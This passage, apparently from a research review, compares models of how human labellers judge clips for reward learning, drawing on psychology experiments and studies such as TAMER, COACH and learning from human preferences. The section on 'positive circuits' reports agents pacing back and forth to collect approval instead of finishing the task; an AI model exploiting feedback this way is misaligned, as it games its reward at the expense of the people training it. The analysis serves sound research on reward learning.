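In the first experiment, 16 people watched a dot travel through a simple room with a wall and three possible destinations, A, B and C. The instructions described the dot as an intelligent alien heading for one of them. The animation paused partway, and people rated how likely each destination was. Baker and colleagues compared these ratings with a model in which the alien takes fairly efficient routes but may occasionally change its mind, and found a correlation of 0.97.

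A much simpler rule, which assumes that the alien wants whatever it has just moved towards, reached 0.96. The two rules usually give similar results, and differ mainly when the wall had a gap. In some animations, the alien walked around the wall although the gap was a shorter way to B. Its latest steps fit A and B equally well, so the simple rule gave them about the same rating. People thought A was nearly twice as likely as B. They seem to have reasoned that an alien that wanted B would have used the gap, which requires considering a route the alien didn't take.

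An observer who notices that the alien ignored the gap has compared its actual route with a better one, which is very close to the comparison behind regret. But the clips in the delivery game show labellers only three moves, so a careful observer and one who just notes the direction of travel will usually reach the same conclusion.

Another experiment tested how people predict routes. Twenty-three people saw up to four journeys by the same alien and then rated which of two routes it would take from a new starting point. One route was direct, and the other made a detour through a particular spot. When the alien had repeatedly gone out of its way to pass through that spot, people expected it to do so again. The predictions of a model that allows for such intermediate stops had a correlation of 0.96 with the ratings. The correlation was 0.54 for models based on changing goals or on the last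 move, and a model in which the alien always heads straight for its final goal had almost no correlation with the ratings (−0.03).

People who predict an agent's future infer a plan from what that agent has done and extend it, rather than automatically imagining the most direct route to the marked goal. This favours choice models in which the labeller extrapolates the behaviour in the clip, as Assmus and colleagues assume, or forms a belief about the particular agent, as Dandekar and colleagues assume. It counts against the regret model's assumption of an ideal agent, at least when the labeller has seen enough to expect something different.

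Baker and colleagues asked people what the alien wanted and where it would go, but not which journey they liked better, so the results don't directly show how labellers compare clips. A labeller's own goals may differ from the ones they attribute to the agent. To score the end of a clip, they would have to predict the agent's route from its apparent goal and then value that route by their own goals. The experiments show that people are good at the prediction. But Baker and colleagues also told participants that the alien was intelligent. When a half-trained robot takes a detour, people may see it as a mistake and expect no particular pattern to follow.

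### A labeller with a short horizon

The robot example shows what limited foresight would do to the choices themselves. Segment A ends two steps from the goal and segment B ends six steps from it, with the same rewards as before. Suppose the labeller imagines the robot taking the best route for a fixed number of further steps and counts nothing beyond them:

| Steps imagined after the clip | Score of A | Score of B | Chance of choosing A |
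|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | −2 | 0.50 |
| 1 | −3 | −3 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 6 | −4 | Above 0.99 |
| 5 | 6 | −7 | Above 0.99 |
| 6 or more | 6 | 2 | 0.98 |

A labeller with a horizon of one step looks ahead but still answers exactly as partial return predicts. With a horizon of two to five steps, they favour A *more* strongly than someone who sees the whole route, because they can see the robot in A reach the goal but not the robot in B. With a horizon of two, A leads by 10 points instead of 4. A learner that assumed full foresight and a $\beta$ of 1 would have to attribute this lead to the four extra steps in B, and would infer that each step loses 2.5 points instead of 1.

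The same labeller, looking five steps ahead, would be indifferent again if the two segments ended 12 and 16 steps from the goal, because only step penalties would fall within those five steps in both cases. If an experimenter fitted a weight on future value to all of a person's choices, that weight would therefore depend on how many of the segments ended near the goal.

This may understate human foresight, because people don't have to treat everything beyond their horizon as worthless. In van Opheusden and colleagues' model, the player searches a few moves ahead and then judges the resulting position by its appearance. A labeller can likewise look at the last frame and guess how far the robot still has to go. If the guess is right, they make the same choice as someone with full foresight, even without imagining any further steps.

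People in the delivery game seem to have had some such substitute, because they gave the value of the last state nearly as much weight as money already earned. On a map of 10 by 10 cells, at least 39 cells are more than five moves from the destination, wherever the destination is. From those cells, people who searched five moves ahead and ignored everything beyond that would have seen only the costs and coins along the way. A general sense of which parts of the map are close to the destination, or predictions stored during practice, would fit the result better.

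Labellers who judge a position by appearance can misjudge it when it looks better than it is. Suppose segment A ends in a dead end, two steps from the goal in a straight line but eight by the only open route, while B still ends six steps away. Labellers who trace the route would score A at 0 and B at 2, and choose A with probability 0.12. Labellers who go by the straight line would choose A with probability 0.98. Both groups want the robot to reach the goal, but a learner that assumed labellers judge the values of positions correctly would use the second group's choices to assign reward to something in the dead end.

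## How people judge decisions and experiences afterwards

People in the planning experiments had to act before they knew how things would turn out, whereas a labeller comparing two recorded clips already knows what happened in both. Psychologists have studied judgements made after the outcome is known for decades, and two of their findings matter for the choice of rule. People let luck affect their opinion of a decision, and they judge an experience largely by its worst moment and its end.

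### Lucky and unlucky decisions

Regret gives the decision to buy a lottery ticket the same score whether the ticket wins or loses. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) tested whether people also judge decisions regardless of how they turn out. In its first experiment, 20 students rated medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician goes ahead with a heart bypass that would relieve a man's pain and lengthen his life, but that kills 8% of patients. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although they had been told to evaluate the thinking behind it.

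A physician might know something that the description leaves out, and a good outcome would then be a clue that the decision was sound. To remove this possibility, Baron and Hershey ran another experiment with gambles settled by a fair roulette wheel. They told 40 people to assume that the person choosing knew no more than they did. The ratings now ran from −30 to 30:

| What the person chose | What happened | Average rating |
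|---|---|---|
| An 80% chance of $300 over a sure $200 | Won $300 | 7.5 |
| An 80% chance of $300 over a sure $200 | Won nothing | −6.5 |
| The sure $200 | The gamble would have won nothing | 15.1 |
| The sure $200 | The gamble would have won $300 | 9.3 |

Across four sets of gambles, winning raised the rating of a risky choice by 9.9 points on average. Even the result of a gamble the person had turned down changed the rating by about 5 points.

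The first experiment was small, but a larger one found the same effect. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the heart bypass case with 692 people in a preregistered study, meaning they published their plan before collecting the data. Each person saw only one version. On average, people rated the physician's decision 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure, a gap of 1.10 standard deviations. When the patient made the decision, the gap was 0.77 standard deviations.

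These effects are larger than the original ones, but they may overstate the effect on labellers who compare clips. Baron and Hershey's students rated both versions of each case, and many remembered their first answer and repeated it. They gave the two versions the same rating in 46% of pairs. A labeller who sees two clips side by side can also notice that the agent made the same decision in both.

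The two studies got different answers on whether people think it is a mistake to judge a decision by its outcome. Baron and Hershey asked eight of their students whether outcomes should count, and seven said no. In the replication, the average answer was above 4 on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes), and only 44 people answered 1 or 2. Some may have thought the question was about possible outcomes, which a good decision-maker should consider. Even so, a designer can't assume that labellers accept the standard behind regret, that outcomes shouldn't count, and merely fail to meet it. The 44 people who said outcomes shouldn't count still gave ratings 0.64 standard deviations higher after a success.

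### What outcome bias does to the lottery example

Knox and colleagues give an expression for the luck in a single step, which is the difference between what the agent got and what it could have expected from its action:

$$\text{luck}_t = r_t + V^*(s_{t+1}) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)$$

Adding up the luck in a segment and subtracting the regret gives the change in expected return. Outcome bias can therefore be written as a weight $\lambda$ on luck:

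$$f(\sigma) = -\text{regret}(\sigma) + \lambda \sum_t \text{luck}_t$$

A weight of 0 gives the regret rule, and a weight of 1 gives the change in expected return. The lottery ticket costs 1 and pays 50 with a chance of 1 in 100, so a win contains 49.5 points of good luck and a loss contains half a point of bad luck:

| Weight on luck | Winning ticket over losing ticket | Winning ticket over no ticket | Losing ticket over no ticket |
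|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.37 |
| 1 | Almost 1 | Almost 1 | 0.27 |

A labeller who gives luck only a twentieth of its full weight chooses the winning ticket most of the time. Regret should therefore predict choices less well than the change in expected return does when clips contain large lucky or unlucky events. The delivery game with random tunnels was too small to test this.

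Baron and Hershey's ratings also count against rules based purely on outcomes. People rated choosing a sure $200 above choosing the gamble even when the gamble had won $300. The gamble had both the better outcome and the higher expected value, $240, so neither a rule based on outcomes nor one based on expected value predicts this. The gamble most like the lottery ticket offered a 10% chance of $200 in place of a sure $20. People rated taking it 2.1 after a win, but rated declining it 8.7 even when it would have won. This is probably because people dislike risk, which none of the five rules includes.

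Judging by these ratings, many labellers would choose a clip of someone not buying a ticket over a clip of someone buying a winning one if asked which showed better thinking. They might well answer differently if asked which clip they preferred. Comparing a winning ticket with a losing one is a better test because the decision is the same in both clips, so the labeller's attitude to risk doesn't affect the comparison.

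Showing two clips together could strengthen the bias. If both start from the same place, each shows the labeller what could have happened in the other, much like seeing the result of a gamble one turned down. Good luck in one clip would then raise its own score and lower the other's. This effect would be indistinguishable from a larger $\lambda$ in the labeller's choices.

Labellers also have good reason to consider outcomes when they don't know the odds. Suppose a labeller thinks there is a 10% chance that the lottery is a generous one, in which 1 ticket in 10 wins, and a 90% chance that only 1 in 100 does. Before the draw, a ticket costs 1 and is worth 0.95 on average, so buying one is a slight mistake. After seeing a win, the labeller should raise their estimate of the chance that the lottery is generous to 53%, which makes a ticket worth 2.87. Even with no outcome bias, a labeller judging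 only the decision would then choose the winning ticket over no ticket with probability 0.87.

A person watching an unfamiliar robot usually doesn't know the odds of each outcome. If the robot falls on a patch of floor, the fall is evidence that the floor is slippery and that walking there was probably unwise. A reward-learning algorithm trained only on the person's choices can't distinguish this sensible inference from outcome bias. Experimenters can separate the two by telling labellers the odds in advance, as Baron and Hershey did with their participants.

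### The worst moment and the end

Partial return assumes that people add up the moments of a clip. *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993) tested whether people do this with pain. In one trial, 32 students held one hand in 14 °C water for 60 seconds. In another, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to about 15 °C, which most still found unpleasant. When asked which trial to repeat, 22 of the 32 chose the longer one, even though it contained all the pain of the shorter one and more.

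The choice depended on whether the ending felt better. Of the 21 students whose discomfort clearly decreased during the last 30 seconds, 17 chose the longer trial, compared with 5 of the other 11.

Kahneman and colleagues also describe an earlier study by Varey and Kahneman that is closer to labelling, because its participants judged a record of somebody else's experience. They read a series of discomfort ratings from 0 to 10, supposedly made by another person every five minutes. They judged the series 2, 5, 8, 4 to be much less unpleasant than 2, 5, 8, even though the extra rating only added five minutes of discomfort. The worst and last ratings together explained 94% of the variation in judgements of such series, and duration explained only another 3%.

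If we treat each rating as a negative reward, three ways of combining them give very different predictions:

| How the labeller combines the ratings | Score of 2, 5, 8 | Score of 2, 5, 8, 4 | Chance of choosing the longer series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | −15 | −19 | 0.02 |
| Average | −5 | −4.75 | 0.56 |
| Average of the worst and the last | −8 | −6 | 0.88 |

A learner that assumed partial return would infer from labellers of the last kind that people enjoy a discomfort level of 4. The first three ratings are the same in both series and cancel out, so only the fourth can explain the choice. To give that choice a probability of 0.88, the learner would have to assign the fourth rating a reward of +2.

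### How much of this carries over to clips

Redelmeier and Kahneman found the same pattern in hospital patients having a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel that lasted between 4 and 69 minutes. The patients reported their pain every minute during the procedure. Their later judgements depended mostly on the worst and final moments, and duration made no significant difference. According to Kahneman and colleagues, the same was true of the doctors and nurses who watched and judged each patient's discomfort without seeing the pain reports.

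A later trial, *Memories of colonoscopy* (Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman, 2003), tested whether the ending itself causes the change. It randomly assigned 682 patients to a normal colonoscopy or to one in which the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it. This made the final minutes less painful (1.7 out of 10, compared with 2.5). Patients who had the milder ending rated their total discomfort at 4.4 out of 10, compared with 4.9 for the others (p = 0.006).

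Average pain was also 0.2 points lower in the group with the milder ending. Judging by how closely average pain and ratings were related across patients, this would account for only about 0.15 of the half-point difference. The ending therefore seems to have a small effect on ratings beyond its effect on average pain.

The same trial gives less support to the idea that people remember only the worst moment and the end. These are the correlations between each measure of pain and the patients' overall ratings:

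| Measure | Correlation with overall rating |
|---|---|
| Average pain | 0.56 |
| Worst pain | 0.44 |
| Pain in the middle | 0.40 |
| Pain at the end | 0.33 |
| Pain at the start | 0.32 |
| Duration | 0.10 |

Average pain was the best single predictor, and pain at the end was barely a better predictor than pain at the start. *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, a meta-analysis of 174 results by Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), had similar findings. The worst or most intense moment and the end together correlated at 0.58 with overall judgements, about as highly as the average of all the moments. Duration had essentially no effect.

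Tully and Meyvis (2016), in *Questioning the End Effect*, argue that people don't give endings extra weight simply because they come last. They reproduced results that seem to show an end effect, but found evidence that other processes were responsible. Their finding doesn't contradict the colonoscopy trial, because a milder ending can improve a memory for some reason other than its position. But it does mean a learner shouldn't give the last step of every clip a fixed bonus.

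If two clips have the same number of steps, a labeller who judges them by their average reward will rank them exactly as partial return does, because the clip with the higher average also has the higher total. The labeller will only seem less decisive, as if $\beta$ were smaller. Neglecting duration becomes a problem for reward learning when the clips differ in length, for example because one robot finishes early. Giving extra weight to the worst moment or the end can change the ranking whatever the lengths are.

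Labellers can also replay a clip, which the students and patients could not do with their pain. Replaying may not help much if people don't consider duration. Kahneman and colleagues found that most students could say which trial had lasted longer but did not use that knowledge when they chose.

### A preference for improvement

People may like a good ending because they like things to get better. In *Preferences for Sequences of Outcomes*, Loewenstein and Prelec (1993) asked 95 Harvard students about free dinners. Most preferred a fancy French restaurant to a local Greek one, and 80% of those who did wanted the French dinner in one month rather than two. But when offered both dinners, one in a month and the other in two months, 57% wanted the Greek dinner first.

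No weighted sum can produce both answers from the same person. Let $w_1$ and $w_2$ be the weights on the first and second month, and $u$ the enjoyment of a dinner. Wanting the French dinner sooner means that $w_1 > w_2$. Wanting the Greek dinner first means that

$$w_1 u(\text{Greek}) + w_2 u(\text{French}) > w_1 u(\text{French}) + w_2 u(\text{Greek})$$

which simplifies to $w_2 > w_1$, because the French dinner is the more enjoyable. The value of the whole depends on the order of its parts, so a learner can't recover it by giving each part its own reward and adding them up.

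The preference for improvement depends heavily on the task. Frederick and Loewenstein (2008), in *Conflicting motives in evaluations of sequences*, asked 100 people who were waiting for possible jury duty to spread 30 movies, 30 massages and 30 severe headaches over eight years. About 47% of the schedules were flat, 26% got better over time and 27% got worse. Frederick and Loewenstein argue that earlier studies found a preference for improvement partly because people had to rate or choose between ready-made sequences, which drew attention to the trend. Labellers who compare clips are also judging ready-made sequences, so they may favour improvement more than people generally do.

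The type of judgement may matter too. Zauberman, Diehl and Ariely (2006), in *Hedonic versus informational evaluations*, report that people's preferences for sequences depend on whether they are judging how an experience felt or what it tells them. Most of the pain studies concern how an experience felt, but a labeller who compares two robots is more likely to be judging which one is doing well.

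Frederick and Loewenstein list several reasons to like an improving sequence. One is that good things are pleasant to look forward to, and another is that each step seems better by contrast with the one before. A third is that people continue the sequence in their heads, sometimes even when the experimenter tells them not to. They may prefer 2, 3, 4 to 4, 3, 2 because they read the first as 2, 3, 4, 5 and so on, and the second as 4, 3, 2, 1. A preference formed this way reflects a forecast of later outcomes rather than a taste for improvement itself.

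### The later future

Rules that include future value also need an assumption about how much a later reward counts. Many learners use a discount factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1 and multiply a reward $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$, so each extra step of delay reduces the reward's value by the same proportion.

People discount delayed rewards at a rate that varies with the delay. In *Beyond time discounting*, Prelec and Loewenstein (1997) describe a pattern of decreasing impatience, in which an extra day of waiting matters a lot if the reward is close and very little if it is far off. They represent this with a hyperbolic function, which multiplies the reward by $1/(1 + at)$, where $t$ is the delay and $a$ sets how steeply the reward is discounted.

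Suppose a labeller discounts this way with $a = 0.1$, so that a reward 10 steps away counts for half its value. A learner with a constant discount factor would match this with $\gamma = 0.933$. But a reward 50 steps away is worth 17% of its value to the labeller and only 3% to the learner. To explain the labeller's choices, the learner would have to estimate that reward at more than five times its actual size.

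Hyperbolic discounting can also reverse a preference. For example, one clip might end one step before a reward of 6, and another ten steps before a reward of 10. The labeller values these at 5.5 and 5.0, and slightly favours the first. If both clips stop 10 steps earlier, the values become 2.9 and 3.3, and the labeller slightly favours the second. A constant discount factor can't produce this reversal, because the extra delay would shrink both values in the same proportion.

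Replacing the constant factor with a hyperbola would not fully solve the problem. Frederick and Loewenstein, drawing partly on their 2002 review with Ted O'Donoghue, report that estimated discount rates vary widely between studies. People discount small amounts more than large ones and gains more than losses. The rate also changes when a question gives a date instead of a number of months. Some of the evidence for decreasing impatience may have another explanation, because most studies compared a short delay with a longer one that contained it. When researchers separated the length of a delay from its starting time, the results also fitted a tendency to give small differences too much weight.

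A person also doesn't seem to have a single discount rate for everything. In the scheduling study, people who took their massages early were about as likely as others to put off their headaches (the correlation was 0.03).

These studies mostly concern people's own money, meals and pain over months or years, whereas a clip may last a few seconds. A labeller has little reason to be impatient about a robot reaching a door ten seconds later. They may still give later rewards less weight because they are unsure that the robot will get there, or because they haven't thought that far ahead. A fitted discount factor would combine impatience, uncertainty and limited foresight, so it wouldn't measure only how much the labeller cares about the future.

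### Good endings and good prospects

A preference for good endings can lead to the same choices as attention to future value. When a clip stops with a robot on its feet near a door, a labeller may choose it because they expect the robot to go through, or because the clip ended pleasantly. In both cases the labeller favours the clip because of its last state, and in most tasks a state that makes a good ending is also likely to lead to good outcomes.

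Judgements of completed lives show that people can prefer a better ending without predicting what comes after it. In *End Effects of Rated Life Quality*, people rated a wonderful life that ended abruptly as better than the same life with some additional, mildly pleasant years. They also rated a terrible life as more desirable with additional years that were only moderately bad. The person is dead in every version, so the raters can't have been counting future years.

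*Posthumous events affect rated quality and happiness of lives* found that a reversal of fortune after someone's death changes how good and how happy people think the life was. The paper suggests that people reinterpret earlier events in light of later ones. A labeller who sees a robot fall at a doorway in a clip might likewise think less of its careful approach to the door.

The delivery game only partly separates the effect of how a clip ends from the effect of what people expect to happen next. Knox and colleagues held the difference in earnings between clips fixed, but not the order in which the van collected the money. A preference for good final rewards would have had little effect on judgments of unfinished clips, because the last move costs between nothing and $3. A preference for good final scenes, such as a van close to its destination, could have had much more influence.

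A better experiment would use pairs in which the two explanations predict different choices. In each pair below, both clips start in the same state and last three steps, and nothing depends on chance. "Worst and last" is the average of the lowest reward and the final one:

| First clip | Second clip | Sum of rewards | Worst and last | Sum plus future value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1, −1, −1, ending in a state worth 6 | −1, −1, −1, ending in a state worth 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
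| −3, −1, −1, ending in a state worth 6 | −1, −1, −3, ending in the same state | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| −1, −1, −3, ending in a state worth 6 | −3, −1, −1, ending in a state worth 4 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.88 |

The last three columns give the chance of choosing the first clip. In the first pair, the rewards are identical at every step and only the prospects differ. Any rule that uses only the rewards inside the clips must predict a tie, whether it adds them, averages them, discounts them or favours an upward trend. Segments A and B in the robot example are another such pair.

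That pair is not quite enough, because the clip that ends with the robot near the goal also has a nicer final frame. The final frames should look equally good, and the difference in prospects should come from what the labeller has been told. For example, one clip could end at a red door and the other at a blue door. The experimenter would tell half the labellers that the goal is four steps beyond the red door and six beyond the blue one, and tell the other half the reverse. The instructions should make no difference if people choose by how the clip looks, but if they count future value, each group should favour the door it believes is closer to the goal.

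The second pair directly tests whether people prefer good endings. Both clips contain the same rewards and stop at the same place, but the rough patch comes early in one and late in the other. Without discounting, all five rules in this report predict a tie. A preference for the clip with the early rough patch would therefore show a preference for good endings or for improvement, unless people take the improvement as a sign of how the agent will do next. To rule that out, both clips could run until the task is over, when the agent has nothing left to do.

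Researchers could get a first answer from the public choices in the delivery game, without recruiting anyone. They would leave out the clips in which the game ends and add the reward on the last move as a fourth term in the weighted score. If the weight on the final state's value stayed near its earlier level, a preference for good final rewards could not explain that weight. This analysis would not rule out a preference for good final scenes, and testing for that would require new clips and the two doors.

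## What agents taught by people reveal about their teachers

Researchers were training agents on human feedback long before they compared choice models, and their results provide another kind of evidence about how people judge behaviour. If an agent learned well when it treated approval as a judgment of what an action would lead to, and badly when it treated approval as a reward to accumulate, that would suggest that people were judging what the action would lead to. The systems below date from 2009 to 2023 and mostly played simple games or controlled simulated robots.

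### Praise that already includes the future

In TAMER, the method in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009), a trainer watches an agent and signals approval or disapproval as it acts. The agent learns to predict this feedback and always takes the action with the highest prediction. It doesn't add up future feedback. Knox and Stone argued that it doesn't need to, because an attentive trainer can consider an action's long-term effects before responding. On this view, a trainer's approval is more like $Q^*(s,a)$, the value of an action including its later consequences, than like the reward $r(s,a)$.

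Knox and Stone (2014) tested the idea in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* by varying the discount factor $\gamma$. An agent with $\gamma = 0$ considers only the feedback on its next action, and an agent with $\gamma = 1$ counts all future feedback in full. They modeled the feedback that each of 19 people had given to TAMER agents in the mountain car task, where a weak car must rock between two hills to reach the top of one, and trained new agents on each model. Agents with $\gamma = 1$ ended with the worst possible score under all 19 models, and agents with $\gamma = 0.99$ did so under 18. Under every model, the agent with $\gamma = 1$ collected more predicted approval than the one with $\gamma = 0$, even though it never reached the hilltop.

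People had given that feedback to agents with $\gamma = 0$, and may have adapted to them. So Knox and Stone recruited new trainers on Mechanical Turk and randomly assigned each to a robot with one of five discount factors. The robot had to find water in a 30-cell maze, where the shortest route took 19 moves. Training stopped after five trips to the water or 300 moves. The 42 trainers left after exclusions were less successful with higher discount factors. Robots with $\gamma = 0$ completed all five trips significantly more often than robots with $\gamma = 1$ (p = 0.0006) or $\gamma = 0.9$ (p = 0.03). They did not do significantly better than robots with $\gamma = 0.7$ (p = 0.44), but each group had only 7 to 10 people, so this comparison could easily have missed a real difference.

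### Walking in circles for approval

The far-sighted agents failed because people tend to give more positive feedback than negative. In two earlier experiments that Knox and Stone re-examined, 45 of 46 trainers had done so, and the other had given equal amounts. Some of these trainers were teaching agents that played Tetris very badly.

Suppose a robot stands one step from its goal. The trainer gives +1 for each step towards the goal and −0.5 for each step away, and the task ends when the robot arrives. The robot can take the last step and collect 1. Or it can step back, step forward and repeat, collecting −0.5, +1, −0.5, +1 and so on for ever:

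| Discount factor | Value of finishing | Value of pacing back and forth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 2.1 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 24.6 |
| 1 | 1 | No upper limit |

This robot turns back at the door when its discount factor is above about 0.82. Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, call this the problem of positive circuits, which are loops of behavior that earn net positive reward. In the maze experiment, about 87% of trainers gave feedback that created at least one such loop.

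Adding up approval failed in the original maze because finishing the task ended the praise. Knox and Stone changed the maze so that a robot that reached the water went straight back to the start and kept collecting feedback. In the example above, a robot that always heads for the goal would then collect 1 on every step, while a robot that paces would average 0.25. Agents in the changed maze generally did well at every discount factor below 1, including 0.99. This result casts doubt on another explanation, that approval already includes the future and the agent therefore counts the future twice.

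The success of the robots with $\gamma = 0$ is better evidence of foresight. A robot that considers only the next piece of feedback can't complete a route of 19 moves unless people praise moves for where they lead. If people had praised only the arrival at the water, the robot would have had no guidance for the first 18 moves. The trainers could see the whole maze, so this result shows that people consider consequences when they can see the route and are trying to teach it.

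Trainers also changed their feedback to suit the learner. At discount factors of 0.99 and 1, most trainers gave more punishment than reward, the reverse of the usual pattern. One trainer of a robot with $\gamma = 0.9$ reported that the robot hardly responded to the reward key and that only punishment worked. At every discount factor, the robots that never reached the water had received a higher ratio of reward to punishment than those that did. The meaning of people's feedback therefore depends partly on how they have seen the agent respond to it.

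### The same step from a good dog and a bad dog

If people score an action against the best one available, as the regret rule assumes, their opinion of the action shouldn't depend on how well the agent usually behaves. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested this with a virtual dog. People on Mechanical Turk had to teach the dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. They learned that earlier training had left their dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. Bad dogs walked straight through the green squares, alright dogs took a safe detour, and good dogs took the shortest safe route.

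Each person watched three walks and used a slider to give feedback after every step, from −50 (a mild electric shock) to 50 (praise and treats). In the first two walks, the dog behaved as described. In the third, every dog took the detour. MacGlashan and colleagues compared the three groups' feedback on the first step of that third walk, because every group saw the same step from the same place.

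To see what the rules predict, treat the choice of route as a single action and suppose that the shortest safe route is worth 10, the detour 7 and the walk through the green 2:

| Dog's usual behaviour | Detour compared with the best route | Detour compared with the usual route | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | −3 | +5 | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −3 | 0 | −18.3 | −23.5 |
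| Good | −3 | −3 | −10.8 | −18 |

Feedback was significantly positive for the bad dogs and significantly negative for the other two groups. A fixed standard can't explain the change of sign. MacGlashan and colleagues propose that people compare an action with the agent's current behaviour, which corresponds to $Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$, where $\pi$ is the agent's current policy. The belief-based model of Dandekar and colleagues has the same form, but it uses the trained agent instead of the current one.

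The alright dogs don't fit the proposal well. They did what they always did, so the predicted feedback is zero, but people punished them at least as much as the good dogs. Perhaps trainers compare a mediocre action with the best one unless the action is a clear improvement. Or they may have lost patience with a dog making the same mistake for the third time.

Praising the bad dogs also involved some looking ahead. One step along the detour achieves nothing by itself, so people who praised that step were probably judging where the dog was going. They may also have been relieved that it wasn't heading for the green.

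This result doesn't apply directly to people who compare clips. When two clips start in the same state and nothing depends on chance, the value of that state cancels, as it does in the belief-based model. A labeller with low expectations may be more pleased with both clips than one with high expectations, and still choose the same clip. Unless the clips start in different states, the agent's usual behaviour can affect the choice only through what the labeller thinks the final states are worth.

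Ho, Cushman, Littman and Austerweil concluded in 2019 that people generally use reward and punishment to communicate, as when someone praises a mediocre step because it is an improvement. MacGlashan and colleagues cite a 2015 paper by the same four researchers for two observations that fit this account. Agents that treat human feedback as reward often fall into loops, and trainers give less feedback as learning goes on. Trainers may also give less feedback because they are tired, so the experiment with the dogs compared the sign of the feedback on a single step.

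MacGlashan and colleagues then built a learning algorithm, COACH, around their proposal and used it to train a small wheeled robot. The robot learned five behaviours with COACH, each in under two minutes, but only the three simpler ones with TAMER. This is much weaker evidence about people than the results with the dogs, because the trainer was one of the researchers and deliberately used teaching strategies that COACH can exploit and TAMER can't.

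### When a learned reward beats the true score

The comparison result most often taken as a sign of foresight comes from Christiano, Leike and colleagues' *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They trained agents on eight simulated robot tasks using comparisons of clips about 1.5 seconds long. With 1,400 comparisons, these agents did slightly better than agents trained on the true score. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was easier to learn from because it gave credit to behaviour that usually comes before a high reward. Marklund and Van Roy cite these results as a sign that people's choices reflect the rewards they anticipate.

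But a program, not a person, made those 1,400 comparisons by adding up the true rewards in each clip and choosing the larger total. The labels followed partial return exactly, so any anticipation in the learned reward must have come from the learning process.

This can happen when a label covers a whole clip and doesn't show which step earned the reward. Suppose landing a jump earns 10, and every clip that shows a landing also shows the take-off. Estimates of 10 for the landing alone fit the labels, as do estimates of 5 each for the take-off and the landing. If training penalises the squares of the estimates, a simple form of the regularisation used to keep models from fitting noise, the learner will settle on the even split, because $5^2 + 5^2 = 50$ while $10^2 = 100$. The agent then receives some reward at take-off, before the true reward arrives, and needs less trial and error to discover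 the jump.

Christiano and colleagues collected human comparisons as well, 700 per robot task and about 5,500 per Atari game. Human labels usually worked as well as computed ones or somewhat worse. They did better in two cases:

| Task | What human labels beat | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ant, a four-legged robot that has to run | The same method with computed labels | Instructions told people to prefer a robot that was standing upright |
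| Enduro, a racing game | A standard algorithm, A3C, trained on the true score | People favoured any progress towards overtaking |

The Ant result reflects the instructions. Enduro may be better evidence of foresight, because a car gaining on another has not yet earned any reward. Two clips without any overtaking have equal partial return, yet people seem to have favoured the car that was closing the gap, even though the instructions told them to judge only what they saw and said it didn't matter whether one player had more lives or had reached a later level.

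Even so, this is a single training run, and Christiano and colleagues' explanation of it isn't based on a count of people's choices. Another algorithm, DQN, did about as well as the agent trained with human labels. Someone told to "pass as many cars as you can" might also see catching up as part of passing, without forecasting anything.

### Which moments carry weight

Partial return gives every step of a clip equal weight. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, let the learner decide how much each step counts:

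$$f(\sigma) = \sum_t w_t \, \hat{r}_t$$

The learned reward $\hat{r}_t$ can depend on everything in the clip up to step $t$, and the weight $w_t$ can depend on the whole clip. A transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, learns both from people's choices. The standard learner in the comparison gives every step the same weight and bases each reward only on the current state and action.

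Kim and colleagues illustrate the weights with two clips of a robot ant in a maze. In the successful clip, the weight rises sharply when the ant turns right towards the goal. In the other, it rises when the ant flips onto its back. The ant's prospects change at both moments, which a labeller who cares about the future would notice. But these are also the most striking moments, so people might remember them best whether or not they were thinking ahead.

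A simpler explanation is that the labellers were following instructions. The researchers labelled the clips themselves and followed written rules for marking down an ant that was falling or moving away from the goal, even if it was closer to the goal than the other ant. The rules reflect a sensible prediction of what such an ant will do next, but the weights may show only that the network learned the rules. Two example clips also can't establish a general pattern.

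Kim and colleagues also trained both learners on computed labels, which always favoured the clip with the larger sum of task rewards. This is a valuable check, because the transformer's flexible weights can't match such labels any better than equal weights do. The scores below are averages over four tasks in each group:

| Tasks | Human labels: transformer | Human labels: standard learner | Computed labels: transformer | Computed labels: standard learner |
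|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant in a maze | 49.4 | 20.2 | 50.0 | 26.3 |
| Hopping and walking robots | 83.7 | 62.4 | 80.1 | 79.6 |
| Robot arm | 74.7 | 72.8 | 77.6 | 77.3 |

In the maze, the transformer leads by 29 points when trained on human labels and by 24 when trained on labels computed by adding up rewards. Most of its advantage there must therefore come from learning better rather than from modeling people's choices more accurately.

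On the hopping and walking robots, the transformer leads by 21 points with human labels and by less than 1 with computed ones, but that difference comes entirely from the two hopping tasks, where results were erratic. In one of them, the standard learner averaged 11.6 with human labels, with a standard deviation of 30 across runs. On the two walking tasks, the transformer's lead was larger with computed labels than with human ones.

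Kim and colleagues found that people's labels often differed from those computed by a program. In one pair, the program chose the ant nearer the goal, but the person chose the other because the nearer ant was upside down. Someone who looked ahead would make the same choice as the person, since an ant on its back is unlikely to do well, but the written rules also required that choice.

### Learning a policy directly from assumed regret

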